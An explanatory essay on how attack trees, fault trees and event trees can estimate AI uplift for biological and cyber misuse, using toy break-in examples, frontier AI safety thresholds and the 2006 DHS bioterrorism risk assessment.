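# Attack trees and AI misuse: can step-by-step models support estimates of biological and cyber uplift?

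## What attack trees are, and what an AI uplift estimate needs

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into sub-goals, and those into smaller ones, until only single steps remain. Security engineers have used attack trees since the 1990s to find the ways into a system and work out which is cheapest or most likely to succeed. Researchers now use the same approach to estimate uplift, which is how much access to an AI model adds to the risk of a biological or cyber attack. Whether a step-by-step model can give a sound estimate depends largely on what the steps represent and how their numbers combine.

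### Opening a safe

The usual starting point is Bruce Schneier's magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999), whose first example is an attacker who wants to open a safe. That goal is at the top of the tree, and below it are four ways to reach it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange beforehand for a faulty installation. Any one of them is enough, so the goal is an OR node. Learning the combination splits into finding it written down or getting it from the owner, and one way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker has to do two things: listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. The steps that the analyst does not split any further are the leaves.

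Schneier marks each leaf possible or impossible and carries the marks up the tree. In the example, two attacks remain possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Each is a minimal attack, meaning a set of leaves that achieves the goal but would not if any leaf were removed. Eavesdropping would have been a minimal attack with two leaves if it had been possible.

The analyst can also put costs on the leaves and combine them by simple rules. For the safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of the whole attack rises only to $60,000, because threatening that person is now cheaper. The effect of a change at one leaf therefore depends on the rest of the tree, whether the change hinders or helps the attacker.

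Schneier also warned that a tree is of little use without knowledge of the attackers. Organised criminals can pay for an expensive attack and will risk prison, while a bored graduate student usually won't bribe anyone. The number on a leaf therefore depends on both the attacker and the system, and it changes over time as attacks become easier.

Practitioners often use attack trees for simpler purposes. In *Threat Modeling*, a textbook for software engineers, Shostack (2014) treats them mainly as a way to list threats and advises readers to build them from OR nodes. A list of alternatives can be useful without numbers. Models of AI misuse use AND nodes much more, because making a weapon or breaking into a company's network takes a series of steps that must all succeed. Such a series is in effect one large AND node, and an error in any of its numbers directly affects the result.

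### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree, a forerunner of the attack tree, in the early 1960s, and Boeing applied it to the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backward through AND and OR gates to the component faults and human errors that could produce it. The method had a poor start at NASA. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recount that a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, which discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

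Security researchers borrowed the idea in the 1990s. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces it from Weiss's "threat logic trees" in 1991 through Amoroso's work in 1994 to Salter and colleagues, who introduced the name "attack tree" in 1998. The article that usually gets the credit appeared a year later.

Fault trees and attack trees look alike, but an attack tree has to account for the attacker's choices. In a fault tree, as Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, the probability at an OR node is the chance that at least one of the faults below it occurs. In an attack tree, it is the highest probability among the alternatives, because the attacker is assumed to pick the best one. The data behind the trees also differ. Engineers extend a fault tree down to the point where, in the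 words of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Fault tree*, "data are available for the failure rate" of the component or operator action. Few steps in a biological attack have such data.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, branching forward from an initiating event, with a probability on each branch. In the reactor analyses that the NRC's *Event tree* describes, the tree branches on whether each plant system works or fails, and every path ends in safe recovery or core damage.

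A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities, with arrows running from each quantity to those whose probabilities depend on it. The graph need not follow the order of the attack, so an analyst can add a node for the attacker's skill and draw arrows from it to every step that skill affects. A plain attack tree has no place for such a node. Kordy and colleagues note that simple bottom-up calculation works for attributes such as cost and time, but that probabilities require either a different method or further assumptions, such as that all the leaves are independent.

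### Uplift in what, and against what?

Uplift is the change in what an attacker can achieve, or in the resulting risk, when the attacker uses AI. Every uplift figure is relative to a baseline, which is the estimate for attackers without useful AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains over what open documents, search engines and ordinary software already offer. A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes trials that compare people who have a model with people who have existing tools such as internet search.

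Developers measure uplift against different baselines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, quotes OpenAI as measuring biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind as measuring against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. The same new model, with the same users, could therefore show large uplift against OpenAI's baseline and much less against Anthropic's.

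The word also covers three different quantities. One is performance on a single task: with a model's help, a person answers more questions correctly or finishes a procedure sooner. Another is the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Better performance on one task may leave that chance where it was, because the attacker still fails at some other step. The last is expected harm per year, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build from four factors:

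expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

AI can increase expected harm without making any single attack more likely to work. Suppose a hundred groups each attack twice a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. Expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI then saves enough labour that each group attacks four times a year, and fifty more groups join in, expected harm triples to $30 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the different routes to greater harm separate names: efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success, volume uplift is more attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims.

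An attack tree with probabilities on its leaves gives the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Task performance serves only as evidence for the probability on a leaf. The tree doesn't cover the number of actors, how often they attempt attacks or the damage they do, so an analyst has to estimate these separately. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes the notation for having no element for the attacker, the asset under threat or the consequences of losing it. Putting costs on the leaves partly helps in estimating the number of actors, because it shows who could afford the attack, though not who would want to carry it out.

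The factors outside the tree can be as uncertain as anything in it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) adopt an earlier estimate that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. For biological risk, they found the evidence too thin to support a quantitative threshold.

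### Capability thresholds and decisions about risk

Developers' own safety policies are a large part of the reason people want these estimates. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Other companies followed, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

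A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic's current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons applies to systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy such weapons, but it doesn't specify how much help is significant. Some thresholds are more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an xAI threshold that requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. That is easy to check, but it measures only the model's answers and doesn't link them to attacks.

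Decisions about releasing a model depend on the harm it could cause, and the same capability can carry quite different risks in a model with strong safeguards and in one that anyone can download. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by its outcome: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. SaferAI, the research organisation behind the four-factor formula, objects to capability thresholds because they do not measure risk. Anthropic still bases its thresholds on capabilities, but its policy now requires published Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk.

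Estimating the expected harm from an AI capability requires a model of how the capability could lead to harm. An attack tree or chain is the obvious candidate because it shows where in the attack the capability would help.

### What a leaf stands for

In Schneier's tree, a leaf is an action against a particular target, such as a specific lock, safe or owner, and the action either works or does not. Fault trees also treat outcomes as binary, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call intrinsic to the method. An analyst who does not know the outcome assigns it a probability, but the model still assumes that the event either happens or does not.

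Uplift is a change in a person's ability, which is a different kind of thing from the usual leaf of an attack tree. Ability comes in degrees. With a model's help, a novice who could never complete a step may complete it one time in ten, or complete it slowly and badly. Oliveira and colleagues observe that the literature treats leaves variously as actions, sub-goals, events and situations. They classify skill separately, as a disposition of the attacker that an attack puts to use. An attacker who has the skill at one step still has it at the next.

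People also differ in ability and in the help they get from AI. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting support, but are still limited by expertise and physical execution. Organised groups can pool skills and turn the same information into operational capacity. States start from a high baseline, so they may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each group of users, whereas a single number on a leaf averages over all of them.

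A single cause can also affect many leaves at once. Reliability engineers call this common cause failure. For example, one manufacturing defect can disable every identical valve in a system that looks safe on paper. An attacker's skill is also a shared cause, as is an AI model that the attacker consults at every step.

Multiplying the average success rates for each step can misstate uplift, as an invented example shows. An attack has two steps. Half the people who try it are experts, who pass each step 90 per cent of the time, and half are novices, who pass each step 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives a 25 per cent chance of success. The true figure across the group is 41 per cent, because the experts tend to pass both steps. Suppose AI raises the novices' success rate to 50 per cent on each step and doesn't change the experts'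 rate. The average for each step rises to 70 per cent and the product to 49 per cent, while the true figure rises to 53 per cent. Multiplying averages therefore gives an uplift of 24 percentage points instead of 12, because the errors in the baseline and AI estimates do not cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

A modeller can avoid this by using conditional probabilities. Anterola and colleagues define the chance of passing each phase of a cyberattack given success in the earlier phases, which makes the multiplication exact. They also acknowledge that their figures do not vary with the type of attacker and that they neglect correlation between stages. Conditional figures are hard to obtain. In the invented case, a trial that tested people on the second step alone, before AI, would find that 50 per cent pass. The calculation requires the pass rate among people who had already passed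 the first step, which is 82 per cent.

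## An office break-in: how costs and probabilities are combined

A roll-up is the rule that turns the numbers on the leaves into one number for the goal. Two reasonable roll-ups can produce different results for the same tree, and can also differ in how much an improvement at one leaf changes the result. A tree with three leaves is enough to show both differences.

*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an attacker who wants to get into an office without permission. The attacker has to pass a turnstile and then get through a secured door, so the goal is an AND node. To pass the turnstile, the attacker can distract the guard and jump over, which costs $30, or forge an access badge, which costs $100. To get through the door, the attacker can use a forged badge or sneak in behind an employee, which costs $80. Each barrier is an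 OR node, and forging a badge is a leaf under both.

### One tree, two minimum costs

There are two ways past the turnstile and two through the door, which makes four combinations. One uses a forged badge at both barriers, so its only step is forging the badge. Two others use the badge at one barrier and another trick at the other, but the trick is unnecessary because the badge opens both. The last combination is to distract the guard and sneak in, and it needs both steps. The tree therefore has two minimal attacks: forge a badge, or distract the guard and sneak in. The badge costs $100 and the two tricks together cost $110, so the cheapest attack costs $100.

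An analyst who works up the tree one node at a time gets a different figure, $110, by adding the $30 cost of distracting the guard at the turnstile to the $80 cost of sneaking in at the door. The analyst rejects the badge at both nodes because, at $100, it costs more than either alternative. Comparing options at a single node doesn't account for the fact that one badge gets the intruder through both the turnstile and the door.

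Both figures are correct. The minimum is $100 if one badge works at both barriers and $110 if the attacker has to forge a new one for each. *Foundations of Attack Trees*, in which Mauw and Oostdijk gave attack trees a formal semantics, uses the second meaning. It defines an attack as a collection in which the same step can occur several times, so the attacker performs a leaf under two nodes twice. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines an attack as a set, which contains each step at most once, so the attacker pays for the step only once.

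According to *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012), a question about cost has to specify whose costs they are, whether the analyst wants the minimum, maximum or average, and whether the attacker can reuse tools. The paper gives "What are the costs of the considered scenario?" as an example of a question that sounds complete but has no definite answer.

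The choice matters for AI misuse because an attacker's expenses are of both kinds. A method the attacker has learned or software they have obtained may be reused at several steps at no further cost, like the single badge, while hours of labour are more like a badge that works only once. A tree that counts the cost of the same knowledge at every step will overstate the cost of the attack and may also make the wrong attack look cheapest.

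### Halving the cost of one step

If a new tool halves the cost of one step and doesn't change the others, the effect on the cost of the cheapest attack depends on which step the tool affects.

| Cost halved | Cheapest attack if one badge serves twice | Cheapest attack if each barrier needs its own badge |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 |
| Distracting the guard, from $30 to $15 | $95 | $95 |
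| Sneaking in, from $80 to $40 | $70 | $70 |
| Forging a badge, from $100 to $50 | $50 | $80 |

If one badge serves twice, halving the cost of a single leaf cuts the cost of the attack by 5, 30 or 50 per cent, depending on the leaf. The effects differ partly because some steps cost more to begin with, and partly because the attacker can choose between the badge and the two tricks. The tricks together initially cost $10 more than the badge, so the first $10 saved on them only brings them level with it. A $15 saving on the guard therefore lowers the cost of the attack by only $5. Halving all three costs at once brings the attack down to $50, the same as halving the cost of the badge alone.

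To estimate the attack's uplift from a test of one step, the analyst therefore has to know what the step's alternatives cost, including those that AI does not affect. The estimate also depends on what the shared leaf means. In the last row of the table, cheaper forgery saves $50 if one badge can be used twice and $30 if it cannot.

### An attacker who knows the cheapest route

Taking the minimum at an OR node assumes that the attacker knows what every route costs and picks the cheapest. Oliveira and colleagues point out that the tree doesn't record this assumption. An attacker who never thinks of forging a badge pays $110, and one who chooses between the two minimal attacks by coin toss pays $105 on average.

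Because the calculation assumes that the attacker already picks the cheapest route, it misses any uplift that comes from choosing a better one. Suppose a chatbot's only contribution is to point out that the badge is the cheaper route. An attacker who would otherwise have paid $110 saves $10, but no leaf changes and the computed minimum stays at $100. This gap matters because good advice about which route to take is a plausible way for a language model to help a novice. The dispute over the US government's 2006 bioterrorism event tree also concerned how well attackers choose and adapt, and SaferAI's cyberattack models have a separate CHOICE node for such decisions.

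The same assumption affects how analysts should handle uncertain prices, and most prices are uncertain. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, call accurate leaf values a key bottleneck because statistics on attackers' capabilities are hard to obtain and historical data are of limited use in such a fast-changing field. Suppose that forging a badge costs either $60 or $140, with equal odds. The average is still $100, so an analyst who enters it at the leaf will again get $100 for the attack. But an attacker who can find out the price in advance will forge the badge if it costs $60 and otherwise use the two tricks for $110, spending $85 on average. Entering averages at the leaves makes the attack look more expensive than it is for an attacker with good information.

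Dang and colleagues replace the single value on a leaf with a range of values, each with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and carry the ranges up the tree. If the badge costs between $60 and $140, the cheapest attack costs between $60 and $110, because the attacker can take the other route for $110 if the badge costs more than that.

### Three probabilities for one break-in

Now give each step a chance of success instead of a price: 0.5 for distracting the guard, 0.5 for sneaking in and 0.2 for forging a badge that works. Assume that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the attacker attempts all three. The badge gets the attacker in by itself with probability 0.2. In the remaining 0.8 of cases the attacker needs both of the other steps to work:

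0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40

Calculating the probability one node at a time gives a lower figure. At each barrier, the attacker has one method that works half the time and another that works a fifth of the time, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Multiplying the two barriers' probabilities gives 0.36. This is correct only if success at one barrier does not affect the chance of success at the other. Here it does, because a badge that opens the turnstile also opens the door.

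A third figure is the success probability of the best single minimal attack. The badge alone succeeds with probability 0.2, and the two tricks together succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the figure is 0.25.

The probability of a break-in depends on how the attacker proceeds. An attacker who tries everything, using one forged badge for both barriers, gets in 40 per cent of the time. If the attacker instead forges two badges separately, each with a 0.2 chance of working, the figure is 36 per cent. An attacker who commits to a single plan gets in 25 per cent of the time at best. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call the 40 per cent figure the total attack probability and distinguish it from the probability of the likeliest attack, here 25 per cent. A study that gives only "the probability of success" may be reporting either one.

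The three calculations also give different answers about uplift. Suppose that AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of success at one step:

| What the attacker does | Baseline | Guard raised from 0.5 to 0.6 | Badge raised from 0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries all three steps, with one badge | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| Tries everything, with a separate badge for each barrier | 0.360 | 0.408 | 0.423 |
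| Commits to the best single minimal attack | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The improvement in forgery is worth nearly twice as much as the improvement in distracting guards to an attacker who tries everything with one badge, but the two are worth the same to an attacker who commits to one plan. Measuring only the best single attack can also miss large changes. If AI had raised the badge's chance of working fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25, the best plan would still have succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and the measured uplift would have been zero. For the attacker who tries everything, the chance of success would have risen from about 29 to 44 per cent.

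### Steps that succeed or fail together

Readers can see the dependence created by the badge because the tree shows one leaf under two nodes. A shared cause such as the attacker's skill does not appear in the tree, but it can change the result by far more than the difference between 0.36 and 0.40, especially in a long chain.

If an AND node has four independent steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. But if every step requires the same skill, and half of all attackers have it and complete every step while the other half lack it and complete none, the chance of completing all four is 0.5, eight times as high. Each step still has a 0.5 chance of success, so a test of any one step would not distinguish the two cases.

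If AI raises the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall chance rises from 0.0625 to 0.1296 when the steps are independent, a factor of 2.07. When the steps all succeed or fail together, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of only 1.2. But the rise in percentage points is smaller for independent steps, at about 7 compared with 10. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overstate uplift as a ratio and understate it as a difference. A headline that AI "doubles the risk" reports the ratio, although expected harm depends on the difference.

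Even a little dependence between the steps changes the result. If the four steps all succeed or all fail together in one attack in ten, and are independent in the rest, the baseline rises from 0.0625 to about 0.106, and the factor falls from 2.07 to 1.66.

The number of steps also matters. With ten independent steps, raising each step's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the overall chance by 6.2. If the steps share one cause, the factor remains 1.2. An analyst who describes the same attack in finer detail should enter a higher chance of success for each small step and a smaller improvement from AI, because otherwise the estimated uplift grows just from dividing the attack into more steps.

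At an OR node, a shared cause lowers the attacker's chance of success instead of raising it. If two alternatives each succeed half the time, an attacker who tries both has a 0.75 chance if they are independent, but only 0.5 if the second fails whenever the first does. Assuming independence is therefore not always cautious, because it makes chains look harder for the attacker than they are and trees with many alternatives look easier.

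Researchers have disagreed about whether an ordinary AND node already implies some dependence. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) quotes Qin and Lee, who held that the steps under an AND node always have "an implicit dependent and sequential relationship". The paper observes that most of the literature seems to contradict this, which means that the modeller has to mark any such relationship explicitly. Qin and Lee also proposed a way to convert an attack tree into a Bayesian network, in which every node of the tree becomes a node of the network, according to a 2013 survey by Kordy and colleagues. If a node for skill with two levels is then added, a network with ten steps needs 21 probabilities where the tree had ten, because it needs two for each step and one for the share of attackers who are skilled.

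Engineers can sometimes build a system so that independence is a reasonable assumption. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (Lanzinger, Reiche and colleagues, 2026) analyses CoRReCt, a system for running programs on hardware that the owner does not trust. CoRReCt runs a program on two machines, and a comparator releases the output only if both produce the same result. An attacker who wants to falsify the output has to corrupt either the comparator or both machines, so the attack has the same structure as the office break-in, with one step that is enough alone and two that work only together. Because the protection is much weaker if both machines have the same flaw, Lanzinger and colleagues suggest using machines from different manufacturers. A defender cannot separate the steps in this way when they depend on the attacker's own skill or access to an AI model.

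Their analysis also shows how much an attack tree can guarantee under good conditions. They derive the tree from the system's design and source code, using a program that checks the code mathematically. The resulting tree contains every attack that could succeed under their model of the system and the attacker. It may include some attacks that would fail, so the risk it gives is an upper bound. A leaf that stands for what a person can do has no source code to check. Whoever builds a tree of such leaves can't be sure it is complete, or know whether it overestimates or underestimates the risk.

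### One operation for AND, another for OR

Costs and probabilities are two cases of a general scheme, which Mauw and Oostdijk set out. The analyst chooses the kind of value to put on the leaves, one operation to combine values at an AND node and another to combine them at an OR node. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list these common choices:

| Quantity | At an AND node | At an OR node |
|---|---|---|
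| Lowest cost | Add | Take the lowest |
| Shortest time, steps done one after another | Add | Take the lowest |
| Shortest time, steps done in parallel | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| Lowest skill needed | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | Multiply | Take the highest |

Whether AI appears to help at all can depend on which quantity is used. Suppose that distracting the guard needs skill level 2, sneaking in needs level 3 and forging a badge needs level 4. The least skilled attacker who can get in has level 3, which is enough to distract the guard and sneak in. This doesn't change if AI makes it easier to distract the guard, since sneaking in still needs level 3, or if AI brings forgery down from level 4 to level 3. Less skilled attackers can get in only if AI makes sneaking in easier or brings forgery below level 3. When the quantity is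 cost, however, any saving on the cheapest attack lowers the result.

Mauw and Oostdijk require that the order and grouping of the values not affect the result, and that the AND operation distribute over the OR operation, as multiplication distributes over addition. Cost meets these requirements. For example, adding the cost of a step to the cheaper of two alternatives gives the same result as adding it to each alternative and taking the lower total. When the requirements are met and no leaf is shared, an analyst can work up the tree node by node and get the same answer as from a full list of the attacks, so two analysts who draw different trees for the same attacks will agree.

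Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defence as an example of a value that can change with how the tree is drawn, even when the attacks are the same. To stop one attack, the defender needs to block only its cheapest step, so the AND operation takes the lowest value. To stop all the attacks, the defender must block each one, so the OR operation adds the values. Suppose every attack needs step A and either B or C, and that blocking A costs $3 while blocking B or C costs $2 each. If the analyst draws A once, with B and C as alternatives beneath a separate node, the result is $3. If the analyst draws two complete attacks, A with B and A with C, the result is $4. The correct answer is $3, because blocking A stops both attacks. An analyst who uses a tree to compare safeguards could make the same error.

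The total attack probability does not fit the scheme either, because the result depends on how the tree is drawn. Suppose an attack needs A and either B or C, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.5, and the attacker tries all three. A tree that includes A once gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is correct. If the tree instead shows two complete attacks, A with B and A with C, each has a probability of 0.25, and calculating node by node gives about 0.44. This is too high because it counts A as two separate chances.

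### What shared leaves do to the calculation

In a tree without shared leaves, a computer can work up from the leaves to the goal by visiting each node once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. For most quantities, this method doesn't work when leaves are shared. For example, the right choice at the office door depends on whether the attacker already has a badge from the turnstile step, and the door's part of the tree doesn't include that information.

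Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg avoid this problem by keeping more than one number. Below the top AND node, they record the minimum cost of each combination of sub-goals: $0 for neither, $30 for passing the turnstile alone, $80 for getting through the door alone and $100 for both. The AND node then takes the last entry. Their method can reproduce both published minimum costs, because the difference between $110 and $100 depends on whether the analyst carries this extra information up the tree. But the number of entries doubles with each added sub-goal, from four for two sub-goals to eight for three.

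Listing all the minimal attacks is no easier. A goal that requires 20 sub-goals, each achievable in two ways, has more than a million minimal attacks. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding even the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when leaves are shared, so no known method is fast on every such tree.

Binary decision diagrams make the calculation manageable in practice. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the leaves, always asked in the same order. For the office, the first question is whether the attacker has forged a badge. If so, the attacker is in. If not, the next question is whether the attacker has distracted the guard. If the guard has not been distracted, the attack has failed. Otherwise, it succeeds only if the attacker sneaks in behind an employee. These three questions cover all eight combinations of success and failure.

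The computer then works backward from the last question. Sneaking in costs $80, and adding the guard brings the total to $110. At the badge question, the attack costs $110 without a badge or $100 with one, so the cheapest attack costs $100. The same chart gives the total probability of success: 0.5 at the last question, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the one before, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40 at the start. No path through the chart passes the same leaf twice, so no leaf is counted twice.

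In the worst case, a diagram still grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Its size also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard. But Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues report that diagrams for real attack trees are often small. They also show how to list the cheapest attacks in order, which for the office would cost $100 and then $110. The second figure is useful for estimating uplift and for defence because it shows how much the attacker's costs can rise if the first route closes.

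Double counting does not affect a few quantities, such as the lowest skill needed, because a level 3 step counted twice still requires only level 3. The problem is worse when values are uncertain. The ranges that Dang and colleagues use do not satisfy the distributive condition, so their method does not extend to trees with shared leaves. Not every tree can be redrawn without shared leaves, but the office tree can, as a choice between the badge and the two tricks.

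Most published models of AI misuse are small enough for a computer to evaluate exactly. Identifying which leaves are really the same is harder. A binary decision diagram avoids double counting any step that the analyst has marked as shared, but it can't detect when two differently named steps depend on the same skill.

### Weighing gain, cost and penalty

A tree with only costs can't show whether an attack is worth the money, and a tree with only probabilities can't show whether a likely attack is too expensive. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, put several numbers on each leaf: its cost, its chance of success, the penalty the attacker can expect if it succeeds and the penalty if it fails. The tree as a whole has one more number, the attacker's gain from reaching the goal. The attacker considers every set of steps that could reach the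 goal and computes

expected profit = chance of success × gain − expected expenses

where the expenses are the costs and expected penalties of all the steps in the set. The attacker then carries out the most profitable set, or stays at home if every set would lose money.

In their example, the attacker needs step C and at least one of A and B. Each step costs 100, succeeds with probability 0.8 and brings an expected penalty of 1,000 whether it succeeds or fails. The gain from a successful attack is 10,000. Attempting A and C succeeds with probability 0.64, so the expected profit is 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. Adding B as a backup adds 1,100 in costs and expected penalties but raises the chance of success to 0.768, and the expected profit rises to 4,380. The most profitable plan therefore attempts all three steps, even though two could be enough. An earlier method by Buldas and colleagues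 allowed only one alternative at each OR node and so missed such plans. Jürgenson and Willemson tested it on 500 random trees and found that it picked the best set of steps in only 17.4 per cent of them.

Suppose that AI raises the chance of success at every step from 0.8 to 0.9. The backup now adds only 0.081 to the overall chance of success, worth 810, and still costs 1,100, so the attacker drops it. The attacker's overall chance of success rises from 0.768 to 0.81, an uplift of about 4 percentage points. An analyst who assumed that the attacker uses A and C throughout would have reported 17 points, and one who assumed all three steps throughout would have reported 12. The attacker benefits mostly through profit, which rises from 4,380 to 5,900.

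The same improvement matters much more for other attackers. If the gain is only 3,000, every plan loses money at the original success rates, so the attacker does nothing. With AI, attempting A and C yields an expected profit of 230, so an attack that would not have happened now has an 81 per cent chance of success. AI therefore adds an attacker here, while it only slightly improves the attack on the larger prize, which would have happened anyway. A tree with only success probabilities would not distinguish these effects, although they belong to different factors in the formula for expected harm.

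Jürgenson and Willemson assume that the steps are independent and that the attacker carries on with the whole plan even after an essential step fails. Their program was practical only for trees with up to about 20 leaves. A more basic problem for misuse models is that gain, cost and penalty must be measured in the same units. That is reasonable for a thief or an extortionist, but it is hard to say what a mass killing is worth to someone who wants to commit one, or what penalty would deter a person who expects to die.

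An attack can do damage without reaching its goal. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) assign damage to intermediate nodes as well as to the goal, and calculate how much damage an attacker can do within a budget. In their example the goal is to stop a factory's production, either by a cyberattack that costs 1 unit or by destroying a robot, which requires forcing a door for 2 units and planting a bomb for 3. The cyberattack does $200,000 of damage. Destroying the robot does $310,000, because the factory loses the robot and the door as well as production. With a budget of 4 units, the attacker can do at most $210,000 of damage, by launching the cyberattack and forcing the door. If either step of the sabotage becomes one unit cheaper, the maximum rises to $310,000. Making the cyberattack one unit cheaper would not raise the maximum, because the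 sabotage would still exceed the budget.

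## The US government's 2006 bioterrorism event tree and its critics

In the office break-in example, the analyst enters costs and calculates the attacker's choice of route by taking the minimum at each OR node. For its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead asked specialists how likely terrorists were to choose each target and each biological agent, and entered their answers as fixed probabilities in an event tree. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that officials not base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS rejected most of the criticism, and the debate continued in the journal *Risk Analysis* until at least 2011.

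### Seventeen stages

A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years. DHS intended its first assessment, in 2006, as the foundation for later ones, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Its main product was a ranking of 28 agents by expected deaths, because the officials who would use it to plan biodefence spending wanted the agents grouped by risk. The method came from nuclear safety. Richard Denning of the Battelle Memorial Institute, DHS's contractor, told the committee that adapting it from reactor accidents to terrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply.

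The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the technical chapter of the review, lists the tree's 17 stages in their fixed order. They run from how often terrorist groups start work on an attack, through the choice of target and agent, to production, transport, the attack and its detection. At several stages the authorities might stop the plot. Each path through the tree was a scenario, and analysts found its probability by multiplying the branch probabilities along it. They multiplied that probability by the scenario's expected deaths, then added up the results for each agent. One agent had 1,184 scenarios and another had 192,928. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people, so it added only a few millionths of a death to the total.

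The branch probabilities could depend on earlier stages, including which of four types of terrorist group was involved. A capable group could therefore have a higher chance of success at several later stages, which a tree with one average probability per step cannot represent.

Most of the specialists worked at Battelle, and intelligence analysts contributed judgements about terrorists' decisions. The original plan was to ask the specialists how likely a group was to choose option A, then how likely it was to choose option B if it rejected A, and so on. According to the slides from DHS, the specialists found these conditional questions hard to answer, so they spread their probabilities over all the options at once and statisticians converted the answers. For example, if four options had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the second would have a probability of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 once the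 group had rejected the first. The specialists also gave a low and a high value for each probability. Analysts turned these into more than 3,000 distributions for the largest tree, drew 500 sets of probabilities from them and calculated the tree for each set.

### Errors, hidden totals and too much detail

The assessment's plainest mistake was in its formula for repeated attacks. Suppose terrorists who have succeeded once succeed in each further attack with probability p, and stop when the authorities catch them. The expected number of successful attacks is 1 + p + p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, that is 10. The National Research Council committee pointed out that the assessment's formula gave 1.25. Battelle's replacement formula gave 91.

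DHS (2008) admitted only this error, and replied that it had not affected the results because they showed only each agent's share of the total risk. An error that multiplies every agent's risk by the same factor does cancel out of the shares. But the chance of repeated attacks depended on the type of terrorist group, and so did the choice of target, which affected the choice of agent. The error may therefore not have cancelled out exactly.

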